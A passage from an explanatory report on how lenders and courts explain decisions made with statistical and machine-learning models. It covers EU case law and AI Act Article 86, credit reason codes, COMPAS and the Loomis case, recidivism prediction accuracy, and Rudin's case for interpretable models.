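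The Court of Justice settled who owes that information in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without this rule, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not.

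In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided by the EU Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, quotes the Court's requirement that the firm explain the procedure and principles behind the actual result in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". The Court added that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, but that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

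The Court refused to accept what this report calls a designation. Sending B the weights of a large network would specify exactly how it works but would not count as an explanation. A counterfactual might count, and the lender can calculate one without translating the network's categories into human concepts. But it is doubtful whether telling B that she would have got the loan if she had made slightly more applications conveys the "principles" the network applied. BEUC argues that an explanation should at least let a consumer recognise that someone may have infringed her rights. B's counterfactual does this only because it looks odd.

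Article 86 of the AI Act can help where Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, as when a loan officer considers a model's output but really decides for herself. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most systems that the Act lists as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect fraud, as the leasing federation Leaseurope points out. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR takes precedence.

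It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to help anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. The amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, in the text adopted by the Council of the EU (2026), neither changes Article 86 nor delays it, so formally it already applies. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify credit models as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and a lender could argue that Article 86 does not cover those models until then.

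The Omnibus also limits the Act's effect on older systems. High-risk systems already in use when those rules start to apply will come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities have a 2030 deadline. On a literal reading, a private lender that doesn't significantly change its network's design might never owe B an explanation under Article 86. She could still rely on the GDPR. The Commission has proposed amending that too, but the changes were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

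### From a score to a phrase

Lenders call their standard phrases reason codes because each one has a number. A traditional scorecard makes them easy to produce because it gives points for each input and adds them up. One method that the official interpretations of Regulation B allow is to compare the applicant's points for each input with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose she has 15 points for credit use, where they averaged 42, and 10 for recent applications, where they averaged 28. The shortfalls are 27 and 18, so credit use comes first in the letter. Because the score is a sum, the shortfalls across all inputs add up to exactly the difference between her total and their average total.

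A network has no separate points for each input, so the lender has to construct something similar. For B it might proceed like this:

1. Choose a baseline. Here it is the approved customer from the earlier example, whose score is 0.
2. Divide the difference between B's score and the baseline's among the inputs, for instance with Shapley values.
3. Rank the inputs by their share and keep the largest few. The official interpretations advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.
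4. Look up the phrase that someone has prepared for each of these inputs.

| Input | Baseline | B | Share of B's score | Phrase in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 | Length of time accounts have been established |
| Recent applications | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Too many inquiries in the last 12 months |
| Credit use | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | (none) |

B will wrongly conclude that her accounts are too new and that she applies for credit too often, when the reverse is true in both cases. If she stopped applying as a result, her score would rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

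The error comes from the last step, the wording of the reasons. Account age did contribute most to her score, but whoever wrote the phrases assumed that old accounts and few applications are good signs. A more neutral phrase such as "recent applications" would be accurate, but B would probably misread it in the same way.

In A's case, the lender loses the category at the second step. The attribution splits her score equally between credit use and recent applications. The letter then lists "credit use too high" and "too many inquiries" as separate reasons, although neither alone would have raised her score.

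Regulation B doesn't limit lenders to the reasons on its sample form. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB pointed out that a lender should add the reasons it commonly uses if the form lacks them. "Your credit use and your recent applications are too high in combination" would be specific, accurate and easy to understand. But someone has to discover the combination before the lender can state it. A model with 20 inputs has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, and the list of inputs doesn't show which of them the network uses.

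### Checking the reasons

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. This is too pessimistic about a single case, because the lender can change the inputs it gave as reasons and run the application through the model again.

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford published tests of this kind in 2022, using explanation tools from seven companies. One test checked whether changing the inputs a tool named altered a credit model's prediction more than changing other inputs did. Some tools reliably identified relevant inputs, even for complex models, but results varied between tools. Krishna and colleagues likewise found that attribution methods often rank the same inputs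 differently. Two lenders with identical networks but different explanation tools could therefore refuse B and send her different reasons.

B's reasons would pass such a test, since changing either input to the baseline's value would get her the loan. The letter names the right inputs but still misleads her. A better test would check what a reader would predict from the letter's wording. Someone who reads "too many inquiries" will predict that fewer would have helped, and the lender can find out in seconds that this is false.

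### The models lenders use

Many lenders still rely on scorecards or logistic regression, both of which add up a separate contribution from each input. Others use boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before. A tree can split applicants by credit use and then split only those with high use by recent applications, so boosted trees form combined categories much as networks do.

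Neural networks have had little advantage on ordinary credit files. In 2021, Björn Gunnarsson and colleagues compared methods on several credit datasets and found that boosted trees did best overall, while deep networks did no better than shallow ones. A lender that uses an untranslatable network may therefore be giving up clear reasons without gaining accuracy, at least when its inputs are a table of named columns.

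Better models and more data can still make a difference to applicants. Upstart, an American lending company that uses machine learning and data such as applicants' education, reported to the CFPB in 2019 that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower for approved borrowers. The comparison was the company's own and doesn't separate the effect of machine learning from that of the extra data.

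In 2020, Tobias Berg and colleagues isolated the effect of data, using purchases on credit at a German online shop. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid, so guessing would score 50%. A credit bureau's score reached 68.3%. Simple facts about the visit, such as the type of device and the email provider, reached 69.6%, and the two together reached 73.6%. The model was a logistic regression, which is easy to read. A refused customer would understand that her email provider counted against her but, as with "age of automobile", she would not see why it mattered.

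Some lenders use networks constrained so that each input can push the score in only one direction. Equifax, a credit bureau, has offered one since 2018 under the name NeuroDecision. A simple way to build such a network is to define every input so that a higher value should mean more risk, and allow only weights of zero or more. Since max(0, x) never falls when x rises, the score can't fall when an input rises.

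This constraint would rule out the invented network's second hidden unit, h2, in which an older account adds to the risk and more applications reduce it. B uses less of her credit than the person halfway between her and A, has made fewer applications, and has an older account. A constrained network that approved the halfway person would have to approve B too. Making fewer applications would also never raise the estimated risk of an applicant refused for "too many inquiries".

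The constraint does not help A. Both inputs to h1 already raise the score, so the combined category can remain, and the letter will still split it in two.

Such constraints usually reduce accuracy only slightly. A 2025 benchmark of boosted trees on five public sets of credit data found that they typically lowered the same measure of accuracy by less than 0.2% on large sets, and by 2% to 3% on small ones where they applied to many inputs. But if quiet customers with old accounts do default more often, a constrained model can't learn this, and an average can hide the resulting errors.

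### When the inputs have no names

Credit files have had an advantage over photographs because people chose and named the columns, but a further kind of model removes it. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), by researchers at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, describes a network with up to 330 million weights that reads a customer's transactions in order, including the amount, date and text description of each. The network learns to summarise them as an embedding, which the bank can combine with its ordinary columns. The published experiments tested the network on recommendations, where it improved on the bank's existing approach. Later that year Nubank told investors that it was also using the technology to set credit card limits, and that it had raised some customers' limits without accepting more risk.

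The four steps from score to phrase fail for such a model because nobody can prepare a phrase for an input that has no meaning on its own. The baseline and the ranking are not at fault. Suppose an applicant has made 2,000 payments. An attribution can divide her score among them, and the top reason might be a $14.20 payment at a pharmacy on 12 March. That reason would be specific and could be accurate, but she could do nothing with it. If the lender instead treats the embedding as a set of inputs, the top reason might be "coordinate 17", which identifies an input but doesn't describe it.

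The lender could group payments under headings that people understand, such as "irregular income" or "frequent cash withdrawals", and attribute the score to those. It would then have to show that the network really uses these groupings rather than others that overlap with them. Researchers face the same problem with concepts in image networks. Methods such as TCAV might help, though their results depend on the examples chosen. The CFPB's example of a customer whose credit limit was cut because of where she shopped shows how specific it once expected lenders to be. A lender that can give no reason more specific than "your transactions" would probably fail to meet its duty under Regulation B, even without the circular.

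### Whether "high risk" means high risk

The reasons in a refusal letter explain why a model classified someone as risky, which assumes that the model's output means what the lender means by "risky". Cappelen and Dever use credit as an example of a system whose outputs need to express human concepts, because the lender asked a question in its own terms and wants the answer in the same terms. That need does not show that the output "Lucie is high risk" has the lender's meaning.

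One natural answer is that the output means whatever the engineers trained the network to predict. In credit scoring this is often a payment at least 90 days late within two years. The lender takes "high risk" to mean something slightly different, that Lucie probably won't repay. Someone who pays 95 days late and then clears the debt with interest counts as a bad risk in training, though the lender may have made money from her. The lender can correct this misunderstanding by reading the definition used in training.

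Despite this definition, the group that the network labels high risk may include people who do not fit the description, because the network learned from a limited set of borrowers. Suppose that, before the network came into use, the lender made loans to 1,000 people whom the network would have refused. Of these, 900 resembled A, and 200 of them defaulted. The other 100 resembled B, and 3 of them defaulted. The default rate for the whole group is about 20%, so if only 4% of the borrowers whom the network would have approved defaulted, the lender would conclude that the label is accurate. It is accurate for people like A, but people like B default less often than the borrowers whom the network would approve.

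The lender could discover this without any theory of meaning, by dividing the refused group and counting defaults in each part. But to know where to divide the group, it needs a description of the people like B. Once the network is in use, the lender also gets no new evidence about them unless it lends to some of them anyway and sees who repays.

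## Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend

Criminal courts also sort people into low and high risk, and a defendant can be jailed partly because of a score. The best-known American tool is opaque because a company keeps its formula secret. Much simpler models that anyone can read predict new arrests about as well.

### From a questionnaire to a score

Nearly every US state uses some form of risk assessment, according to The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained*. Judges may see a score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial or demand bail, which often means jail for people who can't pay. They may also see one when choosing between prison and probation, and parole boards may see one when considering early release.

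Northpointe, now called equivant, makes COMPAS. Staff complete it from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the questions include whether his parents have ever been in jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. The COMPAS report gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial risk, any new crime and violent crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The report also lists needs, such as housing or drug treatment.

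Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes it as a logistic regression on 43 facts about a prisoner. Twenty of these are fixed, such as the prisoner's age at first offence, and the rest can change, such as level of education. Prison staff use the resulting risk level in evaluations that judges consider when ruling on parole.

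### Why COMPAS is opaque

COMPAS has been at the centre of debates about modern machine learning, but Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, point out that it isn't a modern machine learning method. It came out of years of sociological research. Northpointe's documentation describes the violence score as a weighted sum:

raw score = −w₁·(age) − w₂·(age at first arrest) + w₃·(history of violence) + w₄·(vocation and education) + w₅·(history of noncompliance)

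The last three terms are subscales that combine answers from the questionnaire. Northpointe then converts the raw score to the scale of 1 to 10 by comparing it with other people's scores. If this description is right, anyone with the weights and the subscale rules could work out a score by hand, but Northpointe treats both as trade secrets.

Outsiders disagree about how many inputs the COMPAS risk score uses. Researchers have counted 137, but equivant objects in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these describe needs and play no part in the risk score. Science News' *Are computers better than people at predicting who will commit another crime?* puts the number at six. According to *Psychological AI*, outsiders also don't know whether the formula is linear. It may be more complicated than its documentation, but nothing suggests that it is a neural network. Courts' failure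 to understand COMPAS is therefore evidence about secrecy, not evidence that some machine categories can't be translated into human concepts.

### The Loomis case

Wisconsin's highest court considered this secrecy in 2016. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

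Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that using the score meant judging him by a group's record, and that the formula took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

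The court limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether that person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. But a judge may consider the score when deciding whether to order community supervision, and because the alternative is often prison, these limits will be hard to apply.

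Any report to a Wisconsin court that includes COMPAS scores must also carry these warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
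- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

A judge who reads this learns that the weights are secret, but not how far to discount the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

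The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. That year a Kansas appeals court ruled for a defendant named Walls, whose trial judge had refused to show him the full results of a different risk assessment before setting his probation conditions. In 2019 Idaho passed a law that bars trade secrecy claims for pretrial tools in criminal cases and entitles defendants to see all the calculations and data behind their scores. In Europe, the AI Act classes recidivism risk assessment as high-risk, so the right to an explanation under Article 86 should eventually extend to it. The delay to December 2027 that affects credit models also applies here, and public authorities have until 2030 to make existing systems comply.

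### How well the scores predict

Courts might tolerate a secret formula if it predicted much better than anything people can read. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica had published. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Court software no better than Mechanical Turk at predicting repeat crime*, the researchers hired 400 online workers, presumably without expertise in criminal justice, and showed each one descriptions of 50 defendants from a pool of 1,000. Each description gave seven facts, including sex, age and criminal history but not race. The workers predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years.

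Individual workers were right about 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism* gives 67% for the workers' pooled answers. Dressel and Farid also fitted their own logistic regressions. One used the same seven facts and was right 66.6% of the time, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Another did about as well with only age and the number of previous convictions. equivant complained that the study lacked an independent sample to validate its results.

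An even more readable model comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. It adds a penalty for each rule to the error rate. With the setting used for the Florida data, an extra rule had to reduce errors by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. One of the lists it found reads:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
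2. Otherwise, if he or she is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if he or she has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict none.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports an average accuracy of 66.5% for rule lists and 66.0% for COMPAS over ten splits of the data. The results varied by almost two points from split to split, so the half-point difference is weak evidence that the lists are more accurate.

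| Predictor | Inputs | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, individually | seven facts | 62 |
| Untrained people, pooled | seven facts | 67 |
| COMPAS | secret | 65–66 |
| Logistic regression | seven facts | 67 |
| Logistic regression | age and previous convictions | 67 |
| CORELS rule list | age, sex and prior offences | 66.5 |

About 48% of the defendants in the pool were arrested again, so someone who always predicted "no arrest" would have been right 52% of the time. None of these methods does much better than that.

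Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the original experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The workers saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each guess whether they had been right, feedback that judges rarely get. Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants on four datasets. Under the original conditions, they found nearly the same result as the first study, with people correct 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

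People did much worse when few defendants reoffended. Only 11% of the Florida defendants were arrested again for a violent crime. COMPAS and a logistic regression each predicted this with 89% accuracy, while people managed 83% with feedback and 60% without it, mostly because they overestimated the risk. (Predicting that nobody would be arrested would also have scored 89%.)

When reoffending is rare, ranking people by risk is a better test. In one state, where 9% of those released went back to prison, participants who received no feedback saw 15 facts about each person. The half they considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 74% for an established risk tool and 80% for the researchers' own logistic regression. The extra facts improved the regression's ranking but barely helped the participants.

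The experiment gives courts a reason to use a statistical model, particularly when a file contains many facts. It doesn't show how well judges predict, because the participants weren't judges. The most accurate model in that comparison was a logistic regression, which people can read, so the result isn't a reason to use an unreadable model.

### What a neural network adds

Neural networks have improved little on these results. In 1996 Jonathan Caulkins and colleagues found that neural networks predicted recidivism no better than multiple regression. In 2013 Nikolaj Tollenaar and Peter van der Heijden compared methods on Dutch conviction records and found that the classical ones did at least as well as the newer ones. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review from 2022, found that logistic regression performed about as well as more complex models such as random forests,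 which combine many decision trees.

Singh and Castillo trained several models on data about people released from Catalan prisons and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. One model used boosted trees, which combine inputs much as networks do. Only 29% of this 2019 group returned to prison within five years, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of returners a model flags and the share of non-returners it clears. The boosted trees scored 70.7%. A points system with small whole-number weights scored 70.0%, and RisCanvi, which misses 84% of the returners, scored 55.3%. The prison service could therefore greatly improve its predictions and still use a model that staff can read.

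A court that adopted a network for tables of named facts like these would lose the ability to follow the calculation and gain perhaps a percentage point of accuracy, or nothing. A network might do better with richer material, such as full case notes, but it would have to be compared with a simple model given the same information.

### Competing accounts of a secret score

When a formula is secret, outsiders have to reconstruct it from its results, as ProPublica tried to do in 2016. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's finding that Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. ProPublica also fitted a regression to the scores and concluded that Black defendants received higher scores after allowing for age, sex and criminal history.

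Rudin and colleagues object that this regression assumed the wrong relationship between age and the score. Suppose, for example, that a secret tool uses only age, and gives 9 points at age 20, 4 at 40 and 3 at 60. In the file, all the 20-year-olds belong to group X and everyone older belongs to group Y. An analyst who assumes that every year of age counts equally sees the score fall by one point between 40 and 60, and so expects 5 points at age 20. Because the 20-year-olds actually have 9, his regression attributes the other 4 points to membership of group X. The regression fits every score in the file exactly, even though the tool doesn't use group membership.

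(ProPublica's published results actually put people into three age bands, under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Bands that wide can mislead in the same way if one group is younger within a band.)

To estimate the real effect of age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest COMPAS score anyone had at each age, since people with no other risk factors should be at that minimum. These minimum scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that, rather than in the straight line the documentation implies. They subtracted this estimate from everyone's raw score and tried to predict the rest, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error of their best method only from 0.520 to 0.506. They suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

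They may be wrong too. They had none of the answers about work, education or drug use that feed into the scores, and they say nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses. ProPublica's account, theirs and the company's documentation differ on how the score uses its inputs, and outsiders can't tell which is right. Somebody with access to the tool could make progress in minutes by changing one defendant's age and running it again. ProPublica's comparison of error rates doesn't depend on how the scores are calculated, because it uses only the scores and the later arrests.

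### Arrests and groups

Even full disclosure of COMPAS, or a perfect translation of a network, would not make arrests an accurate measure of reoffending. Recidivism tools often learn from new arrests, but the police arrest some people who have done nothing and never catch others who have committed crimes. Singh and Castillo add that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups, so a model trained on arrests can reinforce existing bias.

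Suppose 1,000 people are released into each of two districts, and 400 in each commit a new crime. The police arrest half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would give the first group a risk of 20% and the second 10%, although both are equally likely to offend. A translation might help a judge notice this if it showed that the model relied on the district, but it could not correct the score, because the file has no record of undetected crimes.

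RisCanvi's developers chose a stricter outcome, a new prison sentence that the person begins to serve. This measure can still mislead, because courts are slow and a released prisoner may return to prison for a crime he committed before his first term. It also depends on whom the police catch.

A second difficulty is that the score describes a group. If 60 of every 100 people with a defendant's score are arrested again, even a complete explanation of the formula would not show whether he will be one of them. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never been violent. It expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

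This objection applies to people too. A judge who thinks men with the defendant's record usually reoffend is also judging him by others, with less data and no stated error rate. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made a similar point when it defended using risk tools rather than relying on intuition. The objection is stronger when the decision is about punishment. A sentence is partly a response to what the defendant has done, and what similar people do later is irrelevant to that part. The court accordingly called risk scores a poor fit for setting the length of a sentence.

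### What a defendant needs

Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form, which he noticed only afterwards. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. A defendant therefore needs to see his answers and have the score recalculated with the correct ones. Neither requires translating the model's categories into human concepts. The company could rerun the form without revealing the model's weights, though the defendant would have to trust the company.

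To argue about what the score means, a defendant needs to know which outcome it predicts, over what period, and how many people with his score had that outcome where he lives. Loomis's judge had no such figures for Wisconsin. If the defendant wants to argue that something shouldn't count against him, such as his parents' time in prison, he has to know that it did and by how much. Disclosure would be enough if the score were a weighted sum, but if a network combined his parents' record with his age and his job, somebody would first have to find and describe the combination.

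He would also benefit from knowing whether an equally good model would have rated him differently. Singh and Castillo built 78 readable models of roughly equal accuracy. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test. For everyone else, the prediction depended on which model the prison service chose. The models also weighted the same facts quite differently, so a prisoner could get the same prediction from two models but different reasons for it, even though both sets of reasons accurately described how their model worked.

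Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of these models assigns him, so that he automatically gets the score he might have won on appeal. In their test, this method wrongly flagged 28% of the prisoners who did not return to prison, compared with 43% under the ordinary points system. But it missed 31% of those who did return, up from 17%.

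## Using only models that people can read

Courts could replace COMPAS with a points table or a short list of rules and lose little or no accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the same usually holds for decisions based on records with meaningful columns. If she is right, lenders and courts can often use a readable model instead of a neural network, so they would have no network categories to translate.

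### The argument step by step

Her argument runs like this:

1. A separate explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful. If it matched everything the model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. Someone who receives such an explanation can't tell whether it is wrong in her case, so she can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
3. A readable model is its own explanation, and on records with meaningful columns it is usually about as accurate.
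4. So nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate readable model exists.

Rudin suggests that the law could require models that people can read for certain decisions. Under a weaker rule, a firm that introduces a black box would only have to report how accurate readable models are at the same task.

Three inequalities define exactly whom the invented credit network refuses, so the lender could use them instead of the network. For a much larger network, any explanation short enough to read would probably leave something out. Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may be unfaithful, because it may use different inputs to reach the same answers.

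This complaint works best against explanations of a whole model. Suppose the lender tells applicant A that a value of 0.35 for recent applications would have got her the loan. The statement is true, and the lender can check it by rerunning her file with that value. But it leaves out most of what the network does, so Rudin's other complaint, that explanations omit too much, does apply. She notes, for instance, that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission.

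Whether readable models are as accurate as unreadable ones is an empirical question. Rudin became interested in this question through a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the nineteenth century. The choice of algorithm changed the results by at most 1%. But being able to interpret the models helped her team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

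### The FICO contest

In 2018 FICO, the American credit scoring company, held a contest using data on about 10,000 applicants for home-equity loans. The data had 23 variables for each applicant, such as the months since the oldest account opened, the number of recent credit inquiries and the share of the credit limit in use. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it, but Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead.

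One way to compare such models is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve shows how many defaulters a model catches, and how many good borrowers it wrongly flags, as the lender moves the threshold for refusal. The area under it is the measure that Tobias Berg's team used for the German online shop, the chance that a random defaulter D gets a higher risk score s than a random borrower R who repaid (ties count half):

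AUC = P(s(D) > s(R)) + ½ · P(s(D) = s(R))

Suppose two defaulters have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three people who repaid have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each defaulter with each person who repaid gives six pairs. The defaulter has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Rudin reports in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* that the best black-box models reached an accuracy of 73%, with boosted trees, and an AUC of 0.80, with a two-layer neural network. Her team's entry reached 73.8% and 0.806. It groups the columns, such as those about late payments, turns each group into a small risk score, and combines the ten scores into one. It resembles a network with ten hidden units, except that each unit has a name and a person can follow what goes into it.

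The entry won a separate recognition prize. First prize went to IBM for a model with only six questions, which was 71.8% accurate and had an AUC of 0.62. (If its output is only yes or no, that AUC is odd, because on evenly split data it should equal the accuracy.)

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, tested several kinds of model on ten different parts of the same data:

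| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7 ± 1.7 | 0.757 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2 ± 2.2 | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3 ± 2.4 | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 0.801 |
| Rudin's two-layer additive model | 73.8 ± 2.0 | 0.806 |

A single decision tree with seven endpoints was about 72% accurate. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between parts of the data, so the table doesn't establish that the readable model is better. But it gives a lender no reason to prefer the network. Rudin warns that researchers often tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with. This could have affected her team's comparison, but it wouldn't explain why plain logistic regression did so well.

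### Why many models fit equally well

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed in 2001 that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that shows four conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set contains all the models of some kind that come close to the best one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines it for decision trees as

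R = { T : C(T, D) ≤ (1 + ε) · C(T*, D) }

where D is the data, C is a cost that rises with errors and with the size of the tree, T* is the tree with the lowest cost, and ε is the tolerance. If the lowest cost is 0.30 and ε is 0.05, every tree with a cost of at most 0.315 belongs to the set.

Rudin and her colleagues attribute large Rashomon sets mainly to noise. One of two borrowers with identical files may fall ill and default while the other repays, and no model that uses only the files can predict both outcomes correctly. Noise also makes it easy for a complicated model to fit chance patterns in the training data and then do badly on new cases. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler kind of model, and a larger share of the simpler models perform nearly as well as the best.

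A geometric argument suggests that a large Rashomon set will include readable models. It treats each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together, and assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. Each ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set then contains at least one simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls that fit inside it.

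The conclusion assumes that simple models can always closely approximate complex ones. Rudin and colleagues consider this reasonable because small trees can approximate larger ones, but they accept that exceptions are easy to construct. If a complicated function determines every outcome without noise, very few models may do well, and perhaps none of them will be simple.

A trained network is such a function, because it always gives the same file the same score. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a simple approximation of the network to lose accuracy, even where a simple model trained on real outcomes does not. A lender that cannot translate its network into human concepts may still be able to replace it with a readable model that predicts defaults equally well.

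The TreeFARMS algorithm finds every good small decision tree for a dataset, and researchers have used it to display 1,365 trees for the Florida COMPAS records. A user can search such a collection for a tree that meets further conditions, such as never lowering the predicted risk when someone has more late payments. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) aims to compute these collections more efficiently. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) describes a way to check a decision against all the near-optimal trees without listing them.

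Having many good models also has a drawback, because they can give different reasons for the same decision, as the Catalan prison models did. On the FICO data, scrambling an outside credit-risk estimate raised the loss, a measure of error, by 18% for boosted trees but by only 1% for Rudin's additive model. A readable model lets an applicant see the lender's reason for its decision, but that may not be the reason she is likely to default, if she is likely to default at all.

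### When a simple kind of model is hard to read

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton argues that a linear model is not automatically easier to read than a neural network. A person can follow a weighted sum of five inputs but not of 5,000, and may find a small network easier to work through than a very long list of rules. The inputs can also be obscure. In a study of medical measurements over time, a linear model nearly matched a network only when engineers gave it elaborate hand-built inputs. Even a familiar input can have a misleading weight. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age.

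Lipton is right, but his point doesn't refute Rudin, who doesn't treat all linear models as readable. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That rules out a sum of 5,000 inputs but allows some nonlinear models, such as one in which the risk of a new arrest falls with age and then levels off. Lipton's point about obscure inputs still applies to a model that fits on a card, so someone has to check what the inputs mean as well as how many there are.

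A longer model can still provide a short reason for each refusal if it is a list of conditions, any one of which is enough for refusal. The three inequalities for the credit network have this form. Applicant B meets only the inequality on account age and recent applications. That inequality would be a complete and faithful reason for her refusal even if the model had hundreds of other conditions, although an auditor would still have to read them all.

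### Photographs, text and transactions

Readable models do much worse when the inputs are pixels or raw text. Rudin attributes this to the absence of noise. If a photograph shows a chair, it always shows a chair, so a very complicated model can keep improving until it is nearly always right. Rudin and colleagues accept black boxes where nobody needs a reason or where building a readable model is impractical.

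Long transaction histories don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Repayment is noisy, which favours simple models, but someone must first turn thousands of payments into meaningful columns, and nobody can know in advance how much useful information those columns will miss.

For photographs, Rudin's team has built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, and is about as accurate as the ordinary network the team built it from. But the network also learns what counts as similar, and the experiments with metamers showed that networks can treat pictures as alike when people see no resemblance.

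### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, name the intermediate categories in advance. They work in two steps:

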